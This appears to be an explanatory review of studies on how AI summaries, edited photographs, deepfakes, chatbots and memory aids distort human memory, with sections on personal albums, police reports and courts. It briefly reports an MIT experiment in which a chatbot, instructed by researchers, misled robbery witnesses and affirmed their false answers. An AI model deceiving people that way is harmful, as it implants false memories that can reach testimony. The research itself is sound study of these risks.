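Organisations that use AI to write summaries often rely on a human in the loop, who checks the output before anyone acts on it. The checker may be someone who was there, such as an employee who attended the meeting or a police officer who was at the scene. Sim and colleagues argue that this safeguard can backfire, because reading the summary may change the memory the checker is comparing it with.

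The road sign result supports this argument. After reading the misleading summary, 90 of the 163 participants chose the sign it named. If they had been checking the summary from memory, they would presumably have approved the error.

The argument holds even if the summary changed nobody's memory, because a checker who never noticed the sign can't correct a mistake about it either.

Whether the checker's memory has changed matters more afterwards. If it has, colleagues can no longer recover the original detail by asking the checker. The checker may also seem to confirm the summary independently when they are only repeating what they read in it.

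The argument has limits. The researchers asked participants to remember the video, not to look for mistakes in the summary, and people who are looking for mistakes may read more critically. The wrong sign was also an unusually hard error to catch. A checker would be much more likely to object to a summary in which the pedestrian never enters the road. A checker who replays the video also does not need to rely on memory.

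The order of the steps also matters, because someone who writes down what they remember before opening the summary has a record that the summary cannot affect. The experiment did not include a group that did this, but one would be easy to add.

### Have other groups confirmed the MIT results?

The summary study supports the general finding that AI-made material can mislead people about something they have seen. Its participants saw no edited pictures, so it is closer to MIT's experiment with written articles than to a replication of the photograph experiment. The articles experiment left it unclear whether a misleading AI summary had a reliable effect. The road sign result, with more than 160 people per group, shows that such a summary can mislead people without any conversation with a chatbot.

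A second independent experiment had a similar result. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report on it. Their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), reports that errors in such a report can distort people's memory and perceptions of the incident, and that two safeguards gave partial protection.

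Kimberley Wade, who led the balloon-ride experiment, is a co-author, but no one on the team is from MIT. The study's participants never witnessed the incident, so it tests whether people confuse two texts. It therefore supports the MIT experiment with articles more directly than it supports the one with photographs.

Neither of these experiments can confirm the figure of 2.05 times as many false memories or the higher confidence in the edited-video group. To confirm either result, another laboratory would have to show people edited photographs and videos made from those photographs.

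### Forgetting who had the idea

People can also misremember their work with AI without being given false information. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2026), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues tested how well 184 people remembered which ideas and sentences they had produced alone and which with a chatbot.

Each participant came up with five ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean, and wrote each idea as one to three keywords. They had a chatbot for half of the problems. They then wrote one sentence about each of the 40 ideas, again with the chatbot for only some of them. As a result, some ideas were entirely their own work, some involved AI at both steps, and the rest involved AI at only one.

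About a week later, the researchers showed participants their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, participants said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI.

People remembered the source best when they had not used AI. When they had used the chatbot for the idea but written the sentence themselves, the odds of correctly identifying the source of the idea were 95% lower. When they had thought of the idea themselves but used the chatbot for the sentence, the odds were 86% lower.

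These figures sound more extreme than they are because they describe odds, not percentages of correct answers. Suppose people correctly remembered the source of 90% of the ideas when they had worked entirely alone, which is odds of 9 to 1. Odds 95% lower would mean they were right about 31% of the time, and odds 86% lower would mean 56%, which would still be large drops. People remembered the source of the sentences more easily. Using AI for only one of the two steps lowered their odds of being right about the sentences by about 65%, which in the same example would be a drop from 90% to roughly 76%.

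A response bias could explain part of this. Someone who claims every idea as their own will be wrong only about the ideas that came from the chatbot. But people also did much worse on their own ideas when the chatbot had written the sentence, so they must sometimes have credited the chatbot with ideas they had thought of themselves.

People seem to have remembered using AI for an item but not at which step. This would also explain why, when they had used it for both steps, they did better than the two separate drops would suggest. Zindulka and colleagues report that a computational model of source memory supported their results.

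People were less confident about items that involved AI, but they still overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

This kind of source confusion may have caused many of the errors in the MIT photograph study. The experiment with ideas shows that such confusion can be substantial after a week, whereas the MIT researchers tested people immediately.

The experiment by Zindulka and colleagues does not show that a chatbot causes more confusion than a human partner would, because it had no group that worked with another person. They cite older studies in which people unknowingly claimed other people's ideas after brainstorming together. People also tend to remember what they produce themselves better than what they read, which would make ideas from any partner, human or chatbot, harder to remember.

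### Recalling a robbery with GPT's help

In the MIT robbery experiment, the chatbot questioned witnesses and had instructions to mislead them. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary situation, in which witnesses decide how to use an AI writing assistant.

Twenty-eight people, recruited through a university network, watched a 36-second surveillance video of a break-in and robbery. After 15 minutes, they wrote a statement about it with GPT's help. One group used the standard version, and the other used a version the researchers had instructed to follow an established protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. An hour later, participants answered questions about the facts of the robbery and their impressions of it, and then gave an interview.

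People who used the standard version were more likely to trust what GPT wrote if they felt they understood the event clearly. The standard group also judged the intruder more harshly than the guided group did. In the guided group, how clearly people felt they remembered the robbery better predicted how much they actually recalled.

All of these results are tentative. If the groups were equal in size, each had 14 people, and a correlation among 14 people has to be above about 0.53 to reach statistical significance. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups' averages only if that difference was very large, with a Cohen's d of about 1.1. The study also had no group that wrote without GPT, so it can't show whether using an assistant makes witnesses more or less accurate, only how two ways of setting one up compare.

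Its observations of how people used GPT are more useful. Some participants had it build on what they already remembered, some treated it as a coach to help them recall more, and others asked it for details they might have missed. If GPT's only information about the video was what the participant had typed, any new detail it supplied would have been a guess. A witness who asked for help could therefore receive misleading post-event information that nobody had planned. The researchers would need to compare the chat logs with the video and the final statements to find out how often that happened.

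## Whether labels and warnings protect memory

Participants in the MIT photograph experiment expected "filtered" pictures and saw the label "AI-enhanced image", yet the edits still led to more mistakes. Pataranutaporn and colleagues infer that passive labels may not be enough to protect memory. They may be right, but their experiment did not test this, and studies comparing different warnings suggest that some help.

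### The label in the MIT experiment

The researchers modelled their label on those that social media platforms have begun to use, and they write that they included it to investigate its effectiveness. The preprint is inconsistent about who saw the label, since the methods section mentions all four groups and the discussion mentions only the AI-edited material. Under either description, no participant saw an edited picture without a label, so the researchers could not test whether it worked.

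The edited-image group made 3.8 errors, 1.5 more than the control group. Without the label, the same people might also have made 3.8 errors, meaning the label had no effect, or they might have made 5.3, meaning it prevented half of the extra errors.

The label also gave people little information they could use. In the edited-image group, it appeared on 24 pictures, 12 of which were unchanged, so people couldn't tell from it whether AI had altered the wedding picture, let alone the bride's expression. The words "enhanced" and "filtered" suggest brighter colours or smoother skin, so someone who took them literally had no particular reason to doubt that a military vehicle had been in the original scene.

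A more suspicious participant could only distrust all the pictures. That has a drawback too, because half of them were accurate, and seeing an accurate picture again helps people remember it.

A proper test would have four groups, one for each combination of edited or unedited photographs with or without the label. If scores varied as much as they did at MIT, the test would need roughly 180 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a label that halved the effect of the edits.

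Pataranutaporn and colleagues recommend more noticeable labels, reminders, and prompts to consider whether a picture is accurate. They cite research in which such prompts made people less likely to share misinformation. But someone can decide not to share a picture and still misremember what the original showed.

### Naming AI as the author

In the road sign experiment, Sim, Eiger and Kohno told some participants that AI had written the summary and told others that a person had. According to Neuroscience News, both groups accepted the false detail at the same rate. Participants' trust in AI and their familiarity with it made no difference either.

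Unlike the MIT study, this experiment varied what people believed about the source. But "AI wrote this" is a warning only to readers who expect AI to be less reliable than a person, and it doesn't reveal that this particular summary contains a mistake. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of disclosing AI authorship than about the effects of warning people of errors.

It could also have missed a modest benefit. The misleading summary had 163 readers. If half of them believed a person had written it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would extend about 15 percentage points in either direction. The false sign lowered accuracy by 39 points compared with the correct one, so naming AI as the author could have removed a quarter of that harm, but not most of it.

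People may also underestimate how much AI influences them. *First Impressions* (2026) studied decisions made by participants who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. Most were sceptical of the summaries and said they gave the reviews more weight. Yet the summaries were more influential than the reviews about twice as often as participants reported. If memory works similarly, a label designed to make people more sceptical may not help those who are already sceptical.

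### Warning people that a video is fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a much blunter message in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In three preregistered experiments, they told some participants before a video began that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

The first two experiments used a one-minute video of a fictional local official, John Carter, who seems to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. An actor played Carter in the real version, and the researchers swapped in another actor's face for the deepfake. A control group watched the real version with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from -3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

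In the first experiment, with 175 people, those who received the warning and watched the deepfake gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with -0.40 in the control group. The second experiment, with 275 people, added groups that received no warning and groups that received only a general reminder that deepfakes exist.

The third experiment had 223 participants and used a deepfake of a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessing to eating meat. This time the researchers made the deepfake with generative AI, from a three-minute recording of the actor telling an unrelated story. The table shows how many people in the last two experiments thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

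| Warning | Carter, deepfake | Carter, real video | Palmer, deepfake | Palmer, real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| General reminder | 62.5% | 82.1% | not tested | not tested |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 47.1% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 78.9% |

Across the three experiments, 84 of the 159 people who watched a deepfake after a specific warning still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty. Even among those who said they believed the video was fake, about half relied on it.

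Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that transparency does not entirely cancel the influence of a deepfake, but in their second experiment a specific warning removed about half of it. In the control group, 10.4% thought Carter guilty because of the video. The deepfake raised that figure by 76 percentage points without a warning and by 37 points with a specific one. Measured by average ratings, the warning removed about three-fifths of the influence.

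The remaining effect is also hard to interpret because Carter exists only in the experiment, and the video is nearly all that participants know about him. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story, as people do when they judge a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule this out, although nothing in participants' written explanations suggested that the fictional setting had confused them.

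These experiments also measured judgments of guilt instead of memory. A person who learns that Carter's confession is fake has no earlier, genuine confession to remember. An MIT participant who noticed the bride's smile in the original image may be able to recall it, so a warning might help them more. A participant who never noticed the smile has no memory of it to replace the suspect picture, and is in much the same position as Clark and Lewandowsky's participants.

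Among people who were correctly warned and believed the video was fake, only 20% to 43% mentioned the warning when they explained why. Most pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect. If people trust what they see more than a label, labels may persuade fewer of them as visible defects disappear.

### Warnings before and after misinformation

Research on the misinformation effect does measure memory, and its results on warnings are more encouraging. In 1982 Edith Greene, Marlene Flynn and Loftus found that people resisted misleading information better if they were warned just before reading it. People who were warned this way also read more slowly, which suggests that they were checking the text against what they remembered.

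A warning beforehand isn't always possible, because someone may discover only later that a picture or report was wrong. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 25 studies, Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay examined warnings given after the misinformation but before the memory test. On average, these warnings reduced the misinformation effect to less than half its usual size.

A late warning can't restore a lost memory, so if it works, some people must still have had access to the original detail, or at least have known where the false one came from. The result therefore fits the view that damage to the original memory causes only part of the misinformation effect.

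But a warning can raise scores without helping anyone remember. In the MIT test, participants who knew that the edited picture showed the wrong expression could infer that the bride had been smiling, even if they never noticed her face in the original.

For this reason, it would be useful to record whether a warning leads people to say "unsure", the sensible answer for someone who no longer trusts the second picture and can't remember the first. The MIT participants who saw edited photographs chose "unsure" no more often than the control group did, which suggests that the label did not make them noticeably more cautious. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the control group had also learned to expect filtered pictures.

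### Checking the source and correcting the detail

A label such as "AI-enhanced" applies to a whole picture, while prompts to recall where a detail came from and corrections of a particular error require people to do something more specific.

Source prompts are meant to reduce source confusion, and Lindsay and Johnson's 1989 experiment suggests that they can. A photo app could ask whether the user remembers a detail from the day itself or only from the picture. This might help someone who has mixed up two versions of a wedding photograph. It wouldn't help someone who noticed the bride's expression in only one version, though it might get them to admit that they don't know.

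The experiment on AI-generated police reports gives some support for active checking. Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards, looking for errors in the report and watching body-camera footage of the incident. They describe both as largely effective at reducing the harm to memory and perceptions, but in a conference abstract they call the protection partial.

These safeguards probably work in different ways. Someone looking for errors still has to compare the report with what they remember, whereas someone who watches the footage may answer correctly because they have just seen the answer. In that case the footage is useful, but it has replaced their memory as a source of information and has not necessarily protected it.

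People also have to remember a correction for it to work. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people judged whether videos were real or fake, received feedback and then judged the same videos again. They reversed more than a quarter of their judgments in one collection of videos and about a third in another. Most reversals corrected a mistake, but about a fifth of all judgments were wrong both times, and some correct judgments became wrong. People may have forgotten the feedback, or remembered that a video had a label but not which one.

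The same could happen with an edited photograph. A person might remember the unsmiling bride for years but forget within a week that a label had appeared under the photo. None of these experiments tested this with photographs. Researchers could show people labelled pictures and test their memory after different delays, with and without the label present at the test.

Comparing several labels would also help. One group could see "AI-enhanced image", another "AI changed this woman's face", and a third "AI removed this woman's smile". With the second label, people would know where to be careful but not what the original showed, so it would be the best test of whether a warning can help them recover their own memory. The third would probably produce the fewest errors, but mainly because people could learn from the label what the original showed.

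### The cost of distrust

Warnings can also make people doubt things that are true. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general reminder about deepfakes lowered ratings of Carter's guilt from 2.18 to 1.49 among people who watched the real video, but did not make them significantly more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore recommend against general warnings.

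Wrongly warning people that a specific video is fake is risky too. When the researchers told people that the real Carter video was a deepfake, the share who thought him guilty because of it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A real official caught on camera could exploit this by claiming that the recording is fake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend".

People who see labelled AI material can also come to doubt what they see next. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026), a study from Maes's group at MIT, showed 100 people videos in two phases. In the first, one group watched AI-generated videos, clearly disclosed as such, and the other watched videos made by people. In the second, everyone watched videos made by people. The group that had started with AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic, less confidence in their own judgments,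 and less social connection.

Wolf and colleagues show that disclosure did not prevent the doubt, but they can't tell whether it caused the doubt, because no group saw the AI videos without being told they were AI. The photograph experiment had the same limitation. The doubt may have come from the disclosure, from the strangeness of the videos, or from both.

They did not test memory either, but lower confidence could help or harm it. Doubting an altered photograph may help people hold on to what they remember, but doubting an authentic one may lead them to reject the best available evidence of something they have forgotten. A good label should therefore make people more accurate about both kinds of picture, and an experiment that includes only fakes can't show whether it does.

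### What labelling rules require

Article 50 of the AI Act sets out the European Union's main rules on labels. As Clark and Lewandowsky note, anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake must "disclose that the content has been artificially generated or manipulated". The Act's definition of a deepfake covers realistic but misleading images of objects, places and events as well as people. Under a separate rule, companies that provide generative AI systems must mark their output in a form that software can detect.

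Both duties have exceptions that matter for ordinary photographs. The duty to disclose a deepfake does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a guest who removes a frown from a wedding picture does not have to tell the couple. The marking duty excludes tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the material. Brightening a picture would presumably fall under that exception, but changing a facial expression arguably alters what the picture shows.

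The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to meet the marking requirement. The current deadline can be found in the latest version of the Act.

Neither duty requires anyone to identify the altered detail. A publisher could comply by stating that AI had manipulated a photograph, without mentioning that it had removed the melting ice. For a viewer trying to remember the original, that statement is only a little more informative than the label in the MIT experiment.

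Content Credentials, a voluntary industry standard, can provide more. Cameras and editing programs that support it attach a digitally signed record of where a file came from and how software has changed it. The record can include a small copy of an earlier version and can mark the region that an edit affected, but the standard doesn't require either. Many websites remove the record when someone uploads a picture, and a screenshot doesn't preserve it.

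The signature can reveal later tampering with the record, but it doesn't establish that the scene in the photograph is genuine. Viewers also have to open the record and read it. If the record contains the earlier version, they can compare the bride in the two images, which is probably far more useful than a warning that AI changed something.

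## What it means for edited photographs and personal records

A signed edit record can show a stranger how a picture has changed, but people looking through their own albums usually rely on their memory of the day and of the editing. The MIT results may therefore overstate the danger for some personal photographs and understate it for others.

### What phones change and what they keep

Nearly every phone camera processes a picture before saving it. It merges several exposures, brightens dark areas and sharpens edges, and the owner never sees the separate frames. Most of this processing changes how a scene looks rather than what is in it, but some newer features go further. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, can combine faces from several frames into one group photograph without the owner asking. The Pro models also use generative AI to fill in detail at very long zoom, though they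 save the unenhanced picture too.

Larger changes are usually made only when the user requests them. Google's Magic Editor, Apple's Clean Up and Samsung's Generative Edit can all remove a person or an object and generate the background behind it. Google's and Samsung's tools can also move or resize people, and in 2025 Google Photos began to accept editing requests in ordinary language.

The original usually survives these edits, at least on the owner's phone. Apple Photos keeps it and offers a "Revert to Original" command. Google Photos and Samsung's Gallery let people undo a saved edit or save the new version as a separate copy. These features date from 2025 or earlier and an update can change them, so it is worth testing them on an unimportant picture first.

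Pataranutaporn and colleagues illustrate the danger with a filter that automatically removes bystanders and doesn't keep the original. In their preprint, they describe this as an existing feature of Google Photos and other apps. That seems overstated, because Google's eraser may suggest people to remove, but the user decides whether to remove them and can restore the original. The original is more likely to be lost later, when someone prints only the edited version, sends only that version to a relative, or deletes the original because it looks like a duplicate.

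Combining faces from several frames also produces a different kind of error from those in the MIT study. If the bride smiled two seconds before the main shot, the combined picture shows a moment that never happened, but a guest who remembers her smiling at the wedding is right. In the MIT study, participants answered questions about a photograph, so the same answer could have counted as a false memory. Album owners mostly want to remember the event, and some edits don't interfere with that.

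### From strangers' pictures to one's own album

The table compares the two situations. The last column is a judgement based on the memory research described so far, since the MIT study did not vary any of these conditions.

| MIT experiment | Personal album | Likely effect on false memories |
|---|---|---|
| About five seconds with a picture of strangers | Hours at the event itself | Fewer |
| Researchers chose the edits | The owner often chose them | Fewer, while the owner remembers editing |
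| An "AI-enhanced" label on every picture in the second set | Usually no label | Possibly more |
| One short viewing of the edited picture | Repeated viewings over years | More |
| Test within minutes | Recollection after months or years | More, as memory of the event fades |

These differences don't simply cancel out, because the protective ones are strongest at the beginning. Suppose edits have changed 100 details in someone's album. A month after the events, the owner might remember 80 of those details without help, so the pictures could easily mislead them about only the other 20. Ten years later, the owner might remember only 20 and depend on the pictures for the other 80, so the same edits could mislead them about four times as many details.

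Loftus has described something similar from her own life. When she was in high school, her family's house burned down in a large Los Angeles fire, and a magazine published photographs that she has often looked at since. "My entire memories are just what's in this magazine," she told Requarth (2026), a neuroscientist writing for Longreads. She thought she would have trouble recalling anything the pictures don't show. The photographs were genuine, so this isn't a false memory. But if someone had altered them, she might have had few other memories to compare them with.

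The MIT figures therefore can't be applied directly to a personal album. An increase of 1.5 errors per 12 edits is probably too high an estimate for people who attended a wedding last month, but it could be too low for someone who knows a childhood holiday mainly from photographs.

### People who edited their own photographs

In a study closer to this situation, Wu and colleagues had 12 people edit their own photographs with generative AI. The participants, who lived in Australia and were aged 24 to 54, brought photographs from about one, five and ten years earlier and typed requests for changes. The researchers asked them what they would change to reflect how they had felt, to share the memory, to display the picture, or to match what they remembered.

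Participants requested 133 changes, including 29 to strengthen a mood, 25 to make the story clearer to others and 22 to improve someone's appearance. Only 10 were meant to bring the picture closer to what the participant remembered. When the researchers invited such changes, participants skipped 15 of the 36 opportunities, saying either that the photograph already matched their memory or that they didn't remember the event vividly enough.

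Wu and colleagues conclude that people cared more about "felt memory", their subjective experience of an event, than about factual accuracy. One woman asked the tool to tidy some "Happy Birthday" balloons. It misspelled "Birthday" and altered other parts of the background, but she preferred the result. She explained that the balloons had been neat when she first opened the door, but some letters had fallen off by the time someone took the photograph.

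She may be right, in which case the edited picture and the original are each closer to a different moment of the party. But she said this after seeing the picture with the tidy balloons, which may have influenced her memory. An interviewer can't tell these possibilities apart without some other record of the party.

Participants thought pictures looked much less real when faces had been edited than when the surroundings had. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant as real as the original, edits to faces averaged 2.8 and edits to the surroundings averaged 4.2. One participant said that changing a face made the photograph feel like "looking at another person".

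In the MIT study, edits to people caused the largest increase in errors among participants who saw still pictures. Those participants did not know what the runner or the bride normally looked like. Album owners know their own families, so they might notice a wrong face but accept a sunny sky. If so, changes to the surroundings may be the greater risk in a personal album. But the ratings measured how real the pictures looked, not how well anyone remembered the originals, and better tools may produce more convincing faces.

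The study also suggests that people who edit a picture may not know everything that has changed, because a generative tool may redraw parts they didn't ask it to change. One woman asked the tool to remove a crowd, and it also removed the pier she had used to identify the place. She was briefly unsure which of two places the edited picture showed. Seven of the 12 participants noticed that editing had removed some of the context.

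The same woman had once swapped hats with a friend on a trip. She had the tool replace the friend's hat with her own, then worried that she might forget the swap if the edited picture stayed on her phone. Forgetting it would be different from forming the false memories that the MIT test measured. She might never claim anything false about the trip, but the picture would no longer remind her of the swap.

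Eight of the 12 participants worried that convincing edits might change their memories, and one felt that this had already happened. But all 12 noticed new details or associations while editing, often about events they had forgotten. The researchers didn't check whether these recollections were accurate. Spending an hour with old photographs could bring back real memories, but the participants were also imagining how a scene might have looked, and this kind of imagining helped create false memories in the balloon-ride experiment.

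### Videos of oneself

Personal videos can now show people doing things they never did. OpenAI's Sora app let users record their face and voice, then generate videos of themselves in any scene they described. It reached a million downloads in five days, and OpenAI shut it down six months later.

Requarth interviewed two heavy users. Andrew Deutsch, who works in animation and augmented reality, made a video of himself climbing Mount Rushmore and watched it several times. A few weeks later, while getting his dog ready for a walk, he briefly seemed to remember the climb. "It felt like a memory, very faintly," he said.

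The other user, Elena Piech, makes virtual reality experiences. She said she could sense the layout of an invented futuristic city as if she had stood in it. The videos that unsettled her most were set in her own apartment, which the app had reproduced about "65 percent" correctly. After watching a video of herself and Deutsch on jet skis, she had a slight feeling that they had spent time together.

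These are anecdotes from two people who know each other, one of them a friend of Requarth's. Neither believed that the events had happened. Requarth suggests which brain systems might be responsible, but nobody scanned these users or tested their memories. The accounts show that a generated video can later feel a little like a memory to someone who knows it is fake, but not how often this happens or whether the feeling turns into a belief that the events happened.

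In an interview for The World's *AI may be messing with our memories*, Requarth explained why an AI video might become part of a person's memory. A person makes the video once but may watch it many times, so the memory of making it could fade while the scene becomes more familiar. Requarth added that ordinary photographs can become part of memory too, so the process isn't unique to AI.

People should be less likely to form false memories of implausible events. Loftus told Requarth that someone who sees a picture of themselves in a Siberian prison will know they were never there. A generated video of a dinner with a friend would be harder to reject, because the person has probably had many similar dinners. Videos that show people doing ordinary things may therefore be more likely to mislead them, though a false memory of one more dinner would usually do little harm.

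Better evidence comes from the Warwick experiments, in which doctored videos made people more inclined to believe they had done things they hadn't. But those participants thought the videos were genuine, while Sora users had made theirs themselves. Neither case tested whether people come to believe their own fabrications once they have forgotten making them.

### Changing a memory on purpose

Pataranutaporn and colleagues propose that therapists might use altered pictures to help people with traumatic memories. A patient could look at a series of images, each slightly less distressing than the last, perhaps with a triggering detail blurred or removed. The researchers want qualified professionals to supervise this and say the goal should not be to erase or completely falsify a memory.

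The researchers compare the idea to exposure therapy, but that treatment usually works in the other direction. Patients start with something they can tolerate and gradually face more difficult reminders, which lets them learn that they can cope. A sequence of pictures that removes the difficult parts might instead help them avoid what they fear. Showing the mildest picture first and the original last would fit the established method better and leave the patient with the true picture.

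It is also unclear why the treatment would need a false memory. A patient might feel calmer after seeing a less frightening version of a scene while knowing that the scene didn't happen that way. If the benefit depends on the patient forgetting that the picture is altered, the therapist is relying on the patient being misled, which makes the full disclosure that the researchers recommend harder to achieve. The MIT experiment doesn't help answer this question because it measured mistakes about details, not distress.

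The proposal for self-esteem has the same gap. The researchers suggest improving someone's posture in a picture of a speech they gave, so that they remember the speech as more successful and feel more confident next time. After Piech watched herself dance fluently in a K-pop video made with Sora, she began to feel that she might be able to do it. That feeling could encourage someone to practise or give them a false idea of their ability. Requarth raises the opposite possibility, that people who often see an idealised version of themselves will feel worse about the real one.

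None of this makes the proposals unreasonable, since people already choose which photographs to frame and which to leave in a drawer. But Wu and colleagues cite studies in which taking smartphone photographs improved mood and reminiscence therapy improved quality of life, so researchers would need to show that altered pictures have benefits beyond those of real ones.

One of their participants had the tool add a model house to a photograph from around the time he and his wife decided to build a house. He said the image might serve as an anchor if he later developed dementia. It might remind him of the decision, but it could also persuade him that the model had really been there, at a time when he would be least able to check.

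### Memory aids that answer questions

Maes's group has tested a more direct way to help people remember. Memoro, its memory aid for conversations, answers the user's questions through a headset. In another mode, the user only presses a button and the device guesses what they are trying to recall.

*Memoro* (Zulfikar, Chan and Maes, 2024) tested a memory assistant with 20 people aged 18 to 32. Participants listened to dense two-minute introductions to invented people, then had a conversation about them with or without the assistant's help.

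| | Without Memoro | Asking a question | Pressing the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in recall (out of 100) | 43 | 80 | 77 |
| Correct responses | – | 84% | 71% |
| Incorrect responses | – | 7% | 24% |

(In the remaining cases, Memoro correctly said that it didn't have the answer or misheard the user.)

Memoro gave wrong answers more than three times as often when it had to guess the question, but people felt almost as confident using this mode, and half of the participants liked it best. Some of the mistakes were easy to notice because Memoro had often misinterpreted the request, and users could then ask again. A plausible wrong name would be harder to catch. Zulfikar and colleagues acknowledge that the language model could invent answers, and that retrieving some memories but not others could unintentionally alter what people remember.

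The Memoro study used GPT-3, which is now several generations old, so current models might make fewer mistakes. People rated themselves as better able to recall things with Memoro, but the study did not test what they remembered afterwards without the device, so it does not show that their memories improved.

MemPal, the group's other device, uses a camera worn around the neck to keep a written diary of what its user does. In *MemPal*, Maniar, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested it with 15 people aged 62 to 96 in their own homes. Participants put 20 objects in different places and looked for them about 40 minutes later. They found 81% of the objects without help and 97% with MemPal's spoken directions.

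The 97% figure includes only the searches in which MemPal gave the right answer, which it did 72% of the time, so it is an estimate of what a perfectly accurate MemPal could do. When Maniar and colleagues included the other searches, the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.054). With correct directions, people also searched fewer rooms, an average of 1.1 instead of 1.9, and that difference remained significant with all the searches included.

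Both devices are promising, especially for people who would otherwise lose their independence. According to MIT Media Lab, older adults in another study came to see continuous recording as "integral" rather than intrusive when it gave them immediate and repeated help. But *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a newer assistant, notes that evaluations of such devices have concentrated on what the assistant says and when, which is a separate question from how a wrong answer affects the user's own memory.

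A user who gets a wrong answer about where their keys are will usually find out, because they go to the kitchen and the keys aren't there. They may never discover that an answer about what a doctor said, or whether someone has taken a pill, was wrong. They asked because they don't remember, so they can't easily tell when the answer is mistaken.

MemPal's design makes such a mistake harder to trace. To protect privacy, the system is meant to store only the AI's text and not the pictures it describes. If the diary lists the keys in the wrong room, nobody can check the entry against the image. Zulfikar and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for conversations, in which a device would protect privacy by keeping AI-written notes instead of a full transcript.

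### Keeping the original and the history of its edits

In the MIT study, people who saw the originals twice made fewer errors than people who saw edited versions. That is a reason to keep originals and to look at them. An original left unviewed behind a "revert" button for ten years doesn't help the owner remember what happened, though it can still serve as evidence in a disagreement.

Wu and colleagues recommend that photo apps show a history of edits, let people compare versions side by side and make each change easy to undo. They also suggest warning users before an edit removes a landmark or a sign. These measures would have helped the woman whose photo had the pier removed, since she hadn't asked for that change and might not have noticed it. The researchers haven't tested whether such features reduce false memories.

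They also propose an extra confirmation step before major changes to old photographs, arguing that transformative edits clustered on the ten-year-old ones. The evidence for this is weak, since participants added something to ten-year-old pictures 14 times and to one-year-old pictures 10 times. A better reason is that the owner of an old photograph probably has fewer other memories to correct it with.

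Owners can save an edited photograph as a copy, keep the original in the same album and send both to relatives. A short caption can record what the picture no longer shows, such as "We had swapped hats" or "I removed the people on the pier". It takes a few seconds to write and is easiest to do on the day of the edit, while the owner still knows what changed.

Memory aids need an equivalent. A device could keep the image or recording behind each answer for a limited time and let the user see or hear it before relying on the answer. In the MemPal study, people who saw a correct picture of where they had left an object found it about as often as people who heard a correct description, so showing the evidence need not make the aid less useful. Keeping this evidence would mean storing more private material, including other people's voices and faces, which is probably not worthwhile for finding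 keys but may be for recalling a doctor's instructions.

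## What it means for witnesses, police reports and courts

The experiments suggest that a false detail made by AI could end up in testimony if a witness sees an altered picture online, answers a chatbot's questions, or reads an AI-drafted report before going to court. None of the experiments involved a real investigation.

### From a screen to the witness stand

Pataranutaporn and colleagues worry most about social media. In their example, someone posts an AI-made meme that invents details of a crime scene, and a witness with a vague memory sees it repeatedly and becomes certain of something false. The photograph experiment supports part of this, since people who saw edited pictures made more mistakes about the originals.

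A witness to a robbery saw it in person, and a picture found online will rarely match that view, which should make the two easier to tell apart. But the witness may have seen the robbery for only a few seconds, and may see the picture many times before the trial.

The study did not show how false stories on social media could inflate the confidence of a witness who was unsure at first, although the researchers write that it did. Nobody rated their confidence before seeing the edited pictures, none of the pictures came with a false story about a crime, and edited stills had no significant effect on confidence. Researchers could test this better by staging an event in front of people, letting them come across an altered picture of it days later, and then interviewing them.

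Even a small edit could matter in court. Mogensen's *Video evidence and eye witness accounts* describes one of the study's photographs, in which the researchers added grins to a man and a woman who were not smiling. (If this is the wedding picture, the edit gave the bride a smile rather than removing one.) A witness who wrongly remembers a suspect grinning during a fight could make an accident look like cruelty.

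The robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues is the closest evidence on questioning by a chatbot, but it does not show how often a chatbot would mislead witnesses without instructions to do so. Witnesses may also ask an ordinary chatbot to help them make sense of what they saw, and the police might never learn about the conversation.

The risk from AI-drafted reports is the best supported. The evidence comes from the road sign experiment by Sim, Eiger and Kohno and an experiment by Spearing and colleagues that used an AI-generated police report. But neither team tested police officers reading reports about their own work.

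An officer would usually read an AI-drafted report at least twice, first to edit it and then, perhaps months later, to prepare for court. American courts allow witnesses to refresh their memory from documents. If a witness no longer remembers enough to testify fully, the judge may also let the jury hear a record that the witness made or adopted while the events were fresh in their memory. An officer who signs an AI draft has arguably adopted it, so a mistake in the draft could reach the jury even if the officer remembers nothing about the events.

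### The Steve Titus case

Pataranutaporn and colleagues illustrate the danger with the case of Steve Titus, whom a jury wrongly convicted of rape in the early 1980s. The victim had picked him out of a photo lineup with low confidence, but by the trial, suggestive procedures and further information from the police had made her much more confident. Months later, new evidence pointed to the real attacker, and she realised her mistake. Titus cleared his name, but the case had ruined him financially and emotionally. He died at 35, just before a court was due to hear his lawsuit against the police.

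The case, which involved no AI, resembles the robbery interview more than the photograph experiment. The police gave the victim reasons to feel more certain, much as the generative chatbot did when it told people their answers were correct.

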